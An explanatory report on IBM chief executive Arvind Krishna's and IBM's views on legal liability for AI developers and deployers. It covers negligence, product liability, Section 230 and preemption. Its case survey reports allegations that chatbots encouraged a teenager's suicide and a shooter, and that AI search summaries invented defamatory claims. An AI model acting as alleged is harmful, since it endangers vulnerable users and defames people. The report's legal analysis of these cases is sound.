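# Arvind Krishna and IBM on legal liability for AI developers and deployers

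## What Krishna has said about liability for AI

Arvind Krishna has run IBM since 2020 and is its chairman and chief executive. Since 2023 he has argued that companies that build or use AI systems should be legally liable when those systems cause harm. He has also argued that Congress should not give AI companies the broad protection from lawsuits that online platforms have had since 1996.

IBM sells AI mainly to other organisations. It describes its customers as governments and companies in fields such as financial services, telecommunications and healthcare, and Krishna told TIME (2025), "We are a B2B [business-to-business] company". Its AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (Millward, 2026, *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*). So Krishna is proposing legal risk for an industry in which IBM itself has a lot of money at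 stake, though the public rarely uses IBM's products directly.

### The legal terms

Many American lawsuits over accidental injury rest on negligence. A company is negligent when it injures someone by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible company would take in its place. If a supermarket leaves a spill on the floor for an hour and a customer slips, the customer has to show that a sensible shop would have mopped it up or put out a sign. A shop that checks its floors every ten minutes may owe nothing, even if the customer is hurt just as badly.

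Product liability depends more on the product than on the seller's conduct. If a toaster with a faulty wire sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can often recover damages from the manufacturer by proving the defect, without proving that anyone at the factory was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. An AI developer might take every known precaution and still release a model that does harm. The developer would probably owe nothing under negligence, but it might owe a great deal under strict liability if a court accepted that the model was a product and that it was defective. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product.

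Both kinds of claim come mostly from state law, much of it common law, which judges have built up case by case. When a legislature writes a new duty into a statute, it also has to decide who can enforce it. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the statute. For example, the federal robocall law lets a person who receives an illegal automated call sue the caller for $500. The federal health privacy law has no private right of action, so a patient whose clinic leaks her records can complain to the government but cannot sue under that law.

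Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. For example, Congress has barred states from requiring nutrition labels that differ from the federal one. Preemption can also end lawsuits. Negligence and product liability law comes mainly from the states, so a federal AI law that displaced it would leave injured people with only the remedies Congress provided, if any.

Section 230, the 1996 law behind much of Krishna's argument, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that somebody else supplied. If a diner posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the diner but generally not the review site. The protection generally doesn't depend on how careful the site was, and courts have applied it even where a site knew of a complaint and left the post up. The law has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual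 property, and it does not cover what a service writes itself.

How all this applies to AI is unsettled. The public comments behind *Liability Rules and Standards*, a document from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), showed a need for more clarity on how existing laws apply and what new ones might contain.

### The 2023 essay

Krishna's fullest statement on AI liability is a short essay from autumn 2023. Inquirer Business, in the Philippines, printed it under his name on 10 October as *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). It probably appeared first on IBM's own site, since Politico's *IBM CEO*, an interview from the same month, mentions "a recent blog post" with the company's policy recommendations. By 30 October, IBM's chief privacy officer, Montgomery (2023), was referring readers of *Why AI?* to a piece by Krishna on AI regulation.

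The essay has more than one version. The one for American readers urges "Congress and Administration" to pass what Krishna calls smart regulation. The Philippine printing is addressed to "policy leaders" and lacks the sentence on Section 230. The same is true of a nearly identical statement by Krishna that Daily Tribune's *IBM urges gov't to craft smart AI regulation* quotes at length. Otherwise the versions make the same case, under three headings that Krishna calls tenets.

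He opens by arguing that governments should regulate AI risk, not algorithms. Some uses of AI can do more damage than others, he argues, so rules should depend on the use. His examples of serious damage are misinformation, biased lending decisions and election interference. IBM calls this approach precision regulation, meaning rules aimed at particular risky uses and at the companies best placed to prevent the harm. Krishna cites semiconductors as a precedent. He writes that nobody has ever needed a licence to invent a chip, but governments do regulate when, where and how people use the products. He made the same point at a Milken Institute conference, in Yahoo Finance's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, where he asked his interviewers to imagine a government in 1995 trying to regulate the internet by regulating dial-up modems.

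The liability tenet has the heading "Make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability". ("Creators" is Krishna's word for developers, the companies that build AI models and systems; deployers are the companies that use them in their business or offer them to the public.) Governments have an important role, Krishna writes, but others must bear responsibility too. Legislation should consider the different roles of creators and deployers, and should hold each accountable "in the context in which they develop or deploy AI". He gives two examples:

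- A company that uses AI to make employment decisions cannot claim immunity from charges of employment discrimination.
- A software developer that creates a financial algorithm which "promotes fraudulent activities" should be liable for the potential harm.

He then asks readers to learn from past mistakes with new technologies. He writes that Section 230 "stands as a cautionary tale" and that the country must not create "another broad shield against legal liability, irrespective of reasonable care". He ends the tenet by calling for a balance between innovation and accountability.

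In these examples, the employer is responsible as a deployer for how it hires, and the software company is responsible as a developer for what it built. Both are easy cases because discrimination in hiring and financial fraud were illegal long before anyone used AI for either. A legislature could reach the result Krishna wants without creating any new duty, as long as it made no exception for AI. Neither example covers a developer that took care but whose general-purpose model caused harm when a stranger used it, a case in which negligence and strict liability would give different results. The fraud example is also imprecise. Krishna does not say whether the developer has to know what the algorithm promotes, and he speaks of "potential harm", whereas someone who sues for negligence normally has to show harm that has already happened.

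Krishna objects to a liability shield that protects a company even if it did not take reasonable care. Taken literally, his objection leaves room for a narrower shield that protects only companies that can show they took such care. In the essay, he neither says he wants this narrower shield nor rules it out.

Krishna's remaining tenet is that companies should not need a government licence to develop AI. He expects licensing to raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and entrench a few large firms. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer the regulator. Without licensing to keep careless developers out of the market, something else has to restrain them. In Krishna's scheme, much of that restraint comes from liability, which makes developers pay for harm after it occurs.

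### The interviews of late 2023

Krishna gave his reasons in the interview with Politico in October 2023. The month before, he had attended a closed forum on AI with other technology executives and a group of senators. TheStreet's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023) dates the forum to 13 September and lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the attendees. Politico reported that by the time of the interview Krishna was arguing for accountability in Washington, while others in the industry wanted light regulation.

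Krishna argued mainly from history, saying that "two thousand years of economic history" show that people who are legally liable for what they create behave more accountably. The argument relies on deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to prevent it. Krishna cited no particular episode, and the argument as stated does not establish how much liability is enough or whether too much might keep useful products off the market. It does explain why he wants liability to fall on companies that can change the product or how they use it. He said developers should answer for flaws in their systems that lead to harm, and deployers for problems caused by their own use of the technology. He returned to the example of an employer who tries to avoid responsibility by using a hiring tool.

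Krishna used social media as his counter-example. As Politico summarised the argument, sweeping protections from the early internet still keep social media companies out of court, whereas AI companies that could be sued would be more likely to build safer systems and to obey existing laws such as copyright. The argument is weakest on copyright, because Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims. Platforms' protection against copyright suits comes from a separate 1998 law and depends on conditions such as taking down infringing material on notice. The contrast works better for harms like defamation, where Section 230 does block the claim. IBM had already called for "taking a fresh look at Section 230" in 2019.

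Krishna conceded that IBM would face legal risk under the rules he supports. He thought the risk was limited, in part because IBM mostly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, by contrast, were open to a much wider range of users. He deserves credit for admitting the risk, and he acknowledged that his view "doesn't probably make me very popular amongst everybody". Yet if he is right about who the customers are, the rule he proposes would burden IBM less than it would some of its competitors. This is not an argument against the rule, which should be judged on its effects, but it does mean that IBM risks less by supporting it than it first appears.

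Politico noted that Krishna did not elaborate on how lawmakers should make companies accountable. He said that IBM could have a voice but that Congress and the federal government were "the owners of that", and later said "we can debate how do you make people accountable". He did not say in the interview whether injured people or a government agency should bring the cases, or whether they should have to prove carelessness, so a company could agree with everything he said and still oppose most of the liability bills that a legislature might write.

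IBM had already taken on some accountability by contract. In late September 2023, it announced that it would give legal cover to business customers accused of unintentionally infringing copyright or other intellectual property through its generative AI, as Microsoft had done shortly before. Krishna told Politico that this would "accelerate the market" and set a precedent. Such a promise moves the cost of a lawsuit from the deployer to the developer. It gives the artist or author who sues no new right, and it does not cover other harms, such as a rejected job application.

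Krishna used his strongest wording in an interview with the television network CNBC. He said that legislation should make companies "legally liable for what our models do", meaning that "if your models do bad things, you can get sued" (Storyboard18, *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails*, 2023). He added that he did not suppose this was a very popular viewpoint. The interview had appeared by 10 December 2023, when Plowden shared it on IBM's community site in *IBM was early to AI, then lost its way* (2023).

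This remark goes further than the essay in two respects. Krishna asks for legislation that imposes liability, whereas both of the essay's examples needed only the absence of an exemption. He also speaks of lawsuits, which the essay does not mention. Still, a remark in an interview is not a sound basis for a legal theory. "If your models do bad things" sets no standard of care, and read strictly it would make a developer liable however careful it had been. The essay mentioned reasonable care about two months earlier, which suggests that he had something milder in mind.

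### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Krishna's remarks from these two years concern how much regulation there should be and which level of government should write it. In October 2025 he told reporters in Washington, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, that he wanted federal legislation and was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed. Asked what rules the federal government should impose, he said existing laws, such as those on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer financial protection, would catch anyone who tried to "purposefully misuse AI".

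He did not call for liability in that answer, although the question gave him the chance. Axios printed a condensed interview, so he may have said more. His answer is compatible with the essay, whose two examples also rely on existing law, but it is harder to reconcile with the CNBC interview, in which he had asked for legislation. The answer is also about deliberate wrongdoing. A developer that carelessly releases a defective model has not purposefully misused anything, and mail fraud law would not apply.

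Krishna's next interview was on Fox Business, on 5 May 2026 according to PYMNTS (2026). The federal government was then examining models from Google, Microsoft and others for national security risks. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna asked for a middle course between too many rules and too few. He praised banking regulators for treating AI as one more thing that banks use and supervising it according to its use, and said the same held for healthcare and telecommunications. He accepted security reviews if they took "a few days or a few weeks", but said a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in its competition with other countries. His position restates the essay's first tenet. The published account, a news report with excerpts and not a transcript, does not mention liability.

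Krishna (2026) also does not mention liability in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, a four-sentence statement from 2 June 2026 welcoming President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity. He stresses the security of AI and of open-source software, says that IBM builds and deploys AI responsibly, and offers the company's support. A short congratulatory statement is an unlikely place to discuss liability, so the omission tells us very little.

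In his most recent remarks, in New Delhi on 16 November 2026, Krishna credited the Indian government with restraint and told the news agency IANS that Europe was "the only place where they regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard". According to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), he also said that over-regulation had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all". He did not name the European rules he meant, so he may have been objecting to permissions and paperwork, which he has opposed since 2023, or to something wider. The word "liability" appears only in the agency's own background on India's AI guidelines, which recommend reviewing existing laws for gaps.

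Krishna neither repeats nor withdraws the call for legal liability in any of these four statements, from October 2025 to November 2026. A preference for light regulation is consistent with that call, since a government can require very little of companies in advance and still let courts make them pay for the harm they do.

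## Who should be liable, and who should enforce it

A government that asks little of companies in advance relies heavily on what happens after someone gets hurt: who has to pay, under what rules, and who can bring the case. Krishna's 2023 essay and interviews answer only part of this. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, filled in much of the rest that June, when she replied in writing to questions from senators. Together, their statements rest on four premises:

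1. Liability makes companies more careful.
2. Blame should follow role: the developer answers for flaws in the system, and the deployer for how it uses the system.
3. Existing common law can handle most of the harm that AI causes.
4. Expert agencies, not private lawsuits, should enforce any new AI rules.

Krishna himself has argued for deterrence and for assigning blame according to role. The points about common law and agencies come from Montgomery, who was writing for IBM.

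### Montgomery's answers to the Senate

Montgomery testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, at the same hearing as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman said that harm from AI needed a new liability framework, and Senator Richard Durbin later asked Montgomery whether she agreed. Montgomery (2023) disagreed in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, writing that "there is wisdom in the existing body of common law" and that IBM saw no need for a new framework. She allowed for "discrete situations" in which AI causes a new kind of harm and the law has to rethink who is liable for it.

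Durbin also asked which safeguards IBM supported, and Montgomery listed seven. Five concern what the rules should contain, such as disclosure when consumers are dealing with AI and impact assessments for high-risk systems. The other two concern who makes and enforces the rules. She asked for "Federal preemption of state laws addressing similar concerns" and enforcement by agencies with technical expertise "rather than through a private right of action".

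IBM opposes a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations of a new AI law, but its objection does not extend to lawsuits under existing law. Suppose Congress required banks to check their lending tools for bias, and one bank skipped the check. Under Montgomery's plan, an agency could penalise the bank, but a rejected borrower could not sue over the missing check. The borrower could still sue under existing lending discrimination laws, and a person injured by a careless company could still sue for negligence.

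A new rule might even help that person. In many states, a court can treat the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness, even if the law doesn't let injured people sue under it. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The theory appears in four of the eight suits against OpenAI described in one court motion, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

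Preemption is a bigger threat to private suits, because negligence law is mostly state law. Ordinary negligence claims would survive if Congress displaced only the states' AI statutes, but not if it displaced every state rule on harm from AI, including the common law that Montgomery was relying on. Her phrase "state laws addressing similar concerns" could cover either. She probably meant statutes, since she praised the common law in her next answer, but a court would go by what Congress wrote. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate, Arnold (2023) recommended that any federal AI law include a savings clause, which expressly preserves existing state remedies.

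### Deterrence and the choice of enforcer

Krishna defended deterrence by appealing to economic history. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* similarly argues that product liability gives developers a reason to put safety ahead of speed. It relies on a Senate bill and the bill's supporters, and like Krishna, it doesn't measure the effect. The reasoning is plausible, but it depends on how likely a company is to pay.

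If a developer is about to release a product that has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $200,000. In this hypothetical case, a $50,000 test would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $50,000. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will run the test, because the test costs $50,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected harm.

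If only an agency can bring a case, and it pursues one case in ten and recovers no more than the harm, the test saves the developer $15,000 but still costs $50,000. A developer that considers only its own costs will skip the test, even though running it would leave society $100,000 better off.

| Enforcement | Expected payment without the test | Expected payment with the test | Saving | Worth $50,000 to the developer? |
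|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Agency pursues one case in ten and recovers the harm | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Agency pursues one case in ten and recovers four times the harm | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

So enforcement by agencies alone can undercut the deterrence Krishna wants. This happens where a new rule is the only thing that makes the conduct unlawful, because otherwise the victim can still sue for negligence. The agency can fix the problem by pursuing more than a third of cases or by imposing penalties well above the harm.

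Private suits have gaps too, because some injured people never learn that AI was involved, and others can't afford a lawyer or can't prove what caused the injury. If only one victim in ten sued and won, private enforcement would deter no better than the agency in the second row.

Liability also deters little when a company cannot pay. If the developer in the example had only $2 million to lose, the test would save it only $30,000, so it would again skip the test. Insurance can help victims then, but Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, finds that ordinary business policies typically do not cover mental and emotional harm, which people often allege chatbots caused.

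There is still a good case for agencies. Fathom, a group that works on AI governance, points out that in a negligence suit a lay jury decides what reasonable care required only after the injury, perhaps years after the company made its choices. By then the technology may have changed so much that the verdict gives other companies little guidance. An agency can hire specialists and publish a standard in advance. But Fathom also wants injured people to remain able to sue, so its argument supports standards written by experts more than giving agencies sole power to enforce them.

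An agency can also turn away weak complaints. A statute that awards a fixed sum for every breach gives lawyers a reason to sue over trivial breaches, and a company may settle because settling costs less than winning in court. An agency has less reason to bring such cases, and it can interpret the rule the same way across the country.

Public enforcement can still be split among many courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and reach different answers. A single federal agency would avoid that if federal law also displaced the states' powers, which may be why Montgomery asked for both.

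Montgomery did not say how large the penalties should be or how many cases an agency should be able to pursue. Her proposal could deter more harm than private suits do, or much less, depending on those two numbers.

### Cases that do not fit the two roles

Krishna's rule, that developers answer for flaws and deployers for use, works well when it is clear what went wrong. Montgomery (2023) put more emphasis on deployers. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* compares AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an aeroplane, and notes that the rules for each depend mainly on the use, not the wrench. When Durbin asked her about harm to children, Montgomery wrote that rules should target "those entities that are actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals".

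The wrench comparison makes sense for deciding which uses need strict rules, but it is less helpful for deciding who should be liable. An AI model can fail in ways its user could not have predicted, whereas a wrench does roughly what its user makes it do.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and marks down people over fifty. The employer cannot see this flaw because the developer keeps the software's workings secret. Under Krishna's rule, the developer is responsible for the flaw and the employer for its hiring decisions, so both are responsible if an applicant is rejected because of it. The applicant will probably sue the employer, the only company she has dealt with.

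Arnold describes this as a general problem. The companies closest to the injury are likely to be sued first, although they are often smaller and less able to prevent it. A powerful developer can make this worse by writing contracts that make its customers bear the cost. Arnold proposes joint and several liability, which lets the injured person collect the full amount from any responsible company and leaves the companies to divide the cost. Arnold would also limit contracts that shift the cost to weaker customers.

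Something like this would make Krishna's rule workable. The applicant could recover damages without first having to find out whose mistake it was. The employer would still have a reason to be careful, since it can compare the ages of the people it rejects and hires without seeing inside the software. Montgomery's proposals would also help, because she wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and deployers of high-risk systems to keep testing those systems.

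Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) anyone can download. Suppose a developer releases one with safeguards against fraud, a stranger removes them, and a criminal uses the altered version to defraud pensioners. The criminal is plainly liable but probably has no money. The stranger might count as the developer of the altered version, but the pensioners may never find out who that was.

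That leaves the original developer, but a court may well decide that the alteration breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm, as Arnold warns. Then nobody who can pay is liable. Krishna has not said whether he considers a safeguard that strangers can easily remove a flaw in the system, so it is unclear whether he would accept that result. Arnold suggests requiring safeguards that are hard to remove, and considers strict liability for the harm that criminals do with open models. Strict liability could discourage open release, which Arnold calls a major source of innovation, so Arnold also suggests a safe harbor for careful developers or a rule that covers only the largest ones. IBM has a stake in the question because it releases open models.

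A negligence standard would be a middle course. The developer would be liable only if a reasonable company would have foreseen the misuse and withheld the model or protected it better. This fits Krishna's mention of reasonable care in the essay, though he has not applied it to open models.

In March 2024 Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told reporters in Seoul that the law should hold liable both the people who post deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or audio of real people) and the platforms that are slow to remove them. Those platforms may have had nothing to do with the AI used to make the deepfakes. Padilla added that "our CEO" wanted liability for failing to remove harmful AI-generated content, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Big Tech should be legally liable for deepfakes, IBM VP says*. This is Padilla's account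 of Krishna's view rather than a statement by Krishna.

A platform that hosts a deepfake may be neither its developer nor its deployer. Padilla's reason for including platforms must be that they can stop the harm from spreading, which is the idea behind precision regulation. The same idea might also apply to the company whose software made the deepfake, if it could have blocked the request, but Padilla's quoted remarks do not mention that company. In effect, IBM has two tests for liability: a company's role and its power to prevent harm. The tests usually give the same result. Where they differ, the second is better because it explains why a platform that is slow to act should pay and why an employer that could not have found a flaw should pay less.

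### Common law in practice: Garcia v. Character Technologies

A difficult case soon tested Montgomery's confidence in the common law. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long use of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders in federal court in Florida. The suit also named Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Most of Garcia's claims, including negligence and product liability, relied on law far older than chatbots. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) found that the same was true of most chatbot claims filed by November 2025.

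The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give her a remedy if she proved them. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems. She drew on older cases, including a Florida decision that treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product after a driver allegedly distracted by it hit someone. Judges have long extended the common law by analogy in this way, so this part of the ruling supports Montgomery.

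Conway also allowed the negligence claim. As Fathom explains, Garcia alleged that the developers knew the app was risky and created a foreseeable danger by releasing it. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway declined to hold at that stage that those words were speech. She dismissed Alphabet from the case and rejected the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress.

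Google's position is relevant to assigning blame by role. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and supplied its computing infrastructure. Conway accepted that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component, even though another company ran the app. She also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had knowingly helped the app's maker do wrong. Google strongly disagreed, and a spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

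Some lawyers were unimpressed by the ruling. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought the judge was flummoxed by the heartbreaking facts, the novelty of generative AI and her own uncertainty about the technology. The ruling is a trial judge's preliminary order, so it does not bind other courts, and it did not find that the app was defective or that anyone had been careless.

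No court will now decide those questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). On 15 October 2026, Garcia's side dropped the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again. The terms are not on the public docket. Moen (2026) surveyed court records up to 25 October in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

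Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), so the lawsuits should not be treated as the only cause. If a young AI company goes bankrupt, anyone who has won damages from it may have to queue with its other creditors.

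The largest group of private suits now concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court brought a set of these suits together, twelve by the Volokh Conspiracy's count, so that one court could manage them. Five of the eight described in the motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Plaintiffs filed four more in San Francisco in October, and their lawyers expect these to join the group.

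OpenAI's defences show that the older law leaves questions of causation and duty open. In the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A woman has also sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported.

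The state attorneys general instead rely mainly on consumer protection law. Their October suits accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state using this theory can focus on what the company told the public and may not have to prove what caused a particular death. No court had ruled on these suits by 25 October, according to Moen.

So far, Montgomery has been right that existing law can cover claims about AI. Henson finds that American courts, which used to dismiss suits over harmful algorithms early, increasingly let them proceed. The common law has been much less useful to developers who want to know how much care is enough. Garcia's case lasted almost two years and ended without an answer, and private settlements will keep postponing one. Arnold proposed that Congress declare AI systems products and require developers to test for unexpected abilities, because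 courts might otherwise excuse harm from those abilities as unforeseeable. Congress could do both and still leave most of the common law in place.

### IBM's own interest

Montgomery told the Senate that IBM "is not a consumer-facing company" and wrote that its exposure to products sold directly to consumers was "limited". The chatbot suits described above concern consumer products, so the ordinary negligence and product liability suits that IBM does not object to are mostly against other companies.

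IBM's objection to a private right of action protects the kinds of organisation that buy from it. Montgomery's examples of high-risk AI included decisions about credit, housing and employment. New rules for those uses would bind banks and employers, and a private right of action would let rejected borrowers and applicants sue them. IBM has not given this as its reason, and its commercial interest does not invalidate its arguments about expertise and weak suits. But its position as a whole puts most of the risk of being sued on consumer companies.

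In IBM's defence, Krishna conceded in 2023 that the company would face legal risk. The Garcia ruling suggests the risk is larger than Montgomery's word "limited" implies. IBM supplies models to companies that build their own products on them. If a supplier of underlying technology can be liable for a product that another company runs, selling only to businesses does not fully protect IBM.

Its defenders can also point to the copyright promise of September 2023, which put IBM's money at risk. But that promise covers only intellectual property. A similar promise for discrimination claims would be better evidence that IBM accepts the rule Krishna proposes, because IBM, as the developer, would have to pay for a flaw its customer could not see.

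## Whether AI output should have a legal shield

IBM's preferred approach, ordinary negligence and product liability suits, works only if injured people can bring them. If Section 230 covered chatbot-written text, a judge could dismiss many of those suits without considering whether the company had been careful. The law probably does not cover that text, but the courts have not yet settled the question.

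### Text written by a chatbot

Section 230 protects an online service from claims over "information provided by another information content provider". The law counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing material as its provider. A website can therefore be only the host of some of its content and the provider of the rest, as Gilchrist explains in *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States*.

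In the leading case, Roommates.com required users to disclose legally protected characteristics in a drop-down menu before they could use the service. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped create discriminatory content and so lost its protection. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the test is whether a service "materially" contributes to the content.

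Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a local dentist, and it falsely replies that she lost her licence for fraud. The man typed only a question, so he did not provide the accusation. According to *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026), the company behind such an answer chose the training data, adjusted the model with further training and set the terms on which it runs, and the model then produced the text. On that account, the company is at least partly responsible for creating the accusation. The people who wrote the training data are poor candidates for the "other" provider, because they may never have mentioned the dentist.

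The company's case is stronger when the user supplies the wrongful material. If the man pastes in his own false accusation and asks the chatbot to fix the spelling, the accusation is his. Carson also accepts that a platform may keep its protection when it merely hosts AI-generated text that its users post.

Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect a chatbot's output, according to the magazine Reason. Brown Political Review, a student journal, reports that in 2023 Cox and his co-author, Ron Wyden, opposed extending the shield to chatbots. Their opinion is useful evidence, but courts apply the text Congress passed and aren't bound by legislators' later explanations.

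Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned toward the same view during the Supreme Court argument in Gonzalez v. Google in February 2023, GZERO Media noted. The case concerned YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, and the Court decided it in a three-page opinion without interpreting Section 230. As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended the law to defamation by a chatbot, according to the Daily Journal.

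AI companies have had reasons not to ask for such a ruling. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme, the company won under ordinary defamation law, without invoking Section 230, by arguing that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had little reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win anyway. The two main defences are also hard to combine, because Section 230 helps a company if the words are somebody else's, while a company claiming First Amendment protection for its own speech has to say that the words are its own.

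### Search summaries and other mixed cases

An ordinary search result is a link with a short extract from somebody else's site, which Section 230 was designed to cover. An AI summary above the links is harder to classify. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, and a search engine's summary repeats the claim:

- If the summary quotes the newspaper's sentence, the newspaper provided the false information and the search engine has a good claim to protection.
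- If the summary puts the claim in new words, the wording is the search engine's but the mistake is still the newspaper's. A court would have to decide whether rewording counts as a material contribution.
- If the newspaper was writing about a different restaurant and the summary confused the two, the search engine has created the falsehood and should lose its protection.

A Munich court has ruled on a mix-up like the one in the last example. Google's AI Overviews had confused two publishers with other companies and tied them to scams, drawing connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court treated the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction, according to a July 2026 article in Techdirt's *liability* archive. The ruling applies German law and has no authority in the United States, but the same facts would support treating Google as a content provider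 under the American definition.

American rulings on compiled information are also discouraging for search engines. One court held that the data company LiveRamp was a provider of the dossiers it sold about people because it was partly responsible for creating them. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, objected to the court's view that a company loses protection by "shaping" content. The objection has merit, because every editor shapes content and Section 230 was meant to protect editing. If other courts follow the LiveRamp ruling, Section 230 might not protect even an accurate summary of someone else's false report.

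Judges in northern California have begun to distinguish between platforms' uses of generative AI. In 2024, one held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the second decided in March 2026, the court found that a platform might lose that protection when its AI tools enhance or revise advertisements, depending on how much the tools contribute. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, no court has yet decided whether Section 230 covers AI summaries of user reviews.

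Courts also disagree about algorithms that choose what to show people. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a child fell outside Section 230, but a New York appeals court held in July 2025 that recommendation algorithms remain protected. On 6 August 2026, a New Mexico court ruled against Meta over its algorithms and product design, according to the sequel to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). All three cases involved users' posts, so a company whose model writes the text has a weaker claim to protection than these platforms did.

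Even if AI companies obtained the shield of Section 230, it would now help them less in California, where many of them are based. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in California v. Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's decision to deny it Section 230 protection. A judge can still dismiss a suit early, but a company that loses its motion may have to go through the rest of the case before an appeals court reviews that decision. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to …*, criticised the ruling for making it harder to end suits over user speech early. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, considers early dismissal the law's main benefit.

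### IBM's record on legal shields

IBM argued for a narrower Section 230 several years before ChatGPT. It promoted SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed the shield from services that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking and exposed them to federal civil suits and state criminal charges.

Ryan Hagemann, an IBM policy executive, proposed a more general change in a July 2019 post for IBM. Platforms would keep their exemption only if they took "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful uses of their services, for instance by quickly finding and deleting posts that sell illegal drugs. Hagemann took the idea from a 2017 paper by Danielle Citron and Ben Wittes. He wanted to keep the separate part of Section 230 that protects companies when they voluntarily act against bad actors.

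The proposal covered only services that host information, make it available to the public, and have the technical means, practical ability and right to moderate it. A social network meets those conditions, but a company that stores a bank's internal records does not because it makes nothing public. Nix (2019) observed in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook, Other Internet Platforms* that the proposal would mostly affect social media and mean fewer changes for older technology companies such as IBM. She also warned that lawsuits could multiply while courts worked out what reasonable care meant. Her objection was fair, and it looks stronger because the settlement of Garcia's suit left the question of care undecided.

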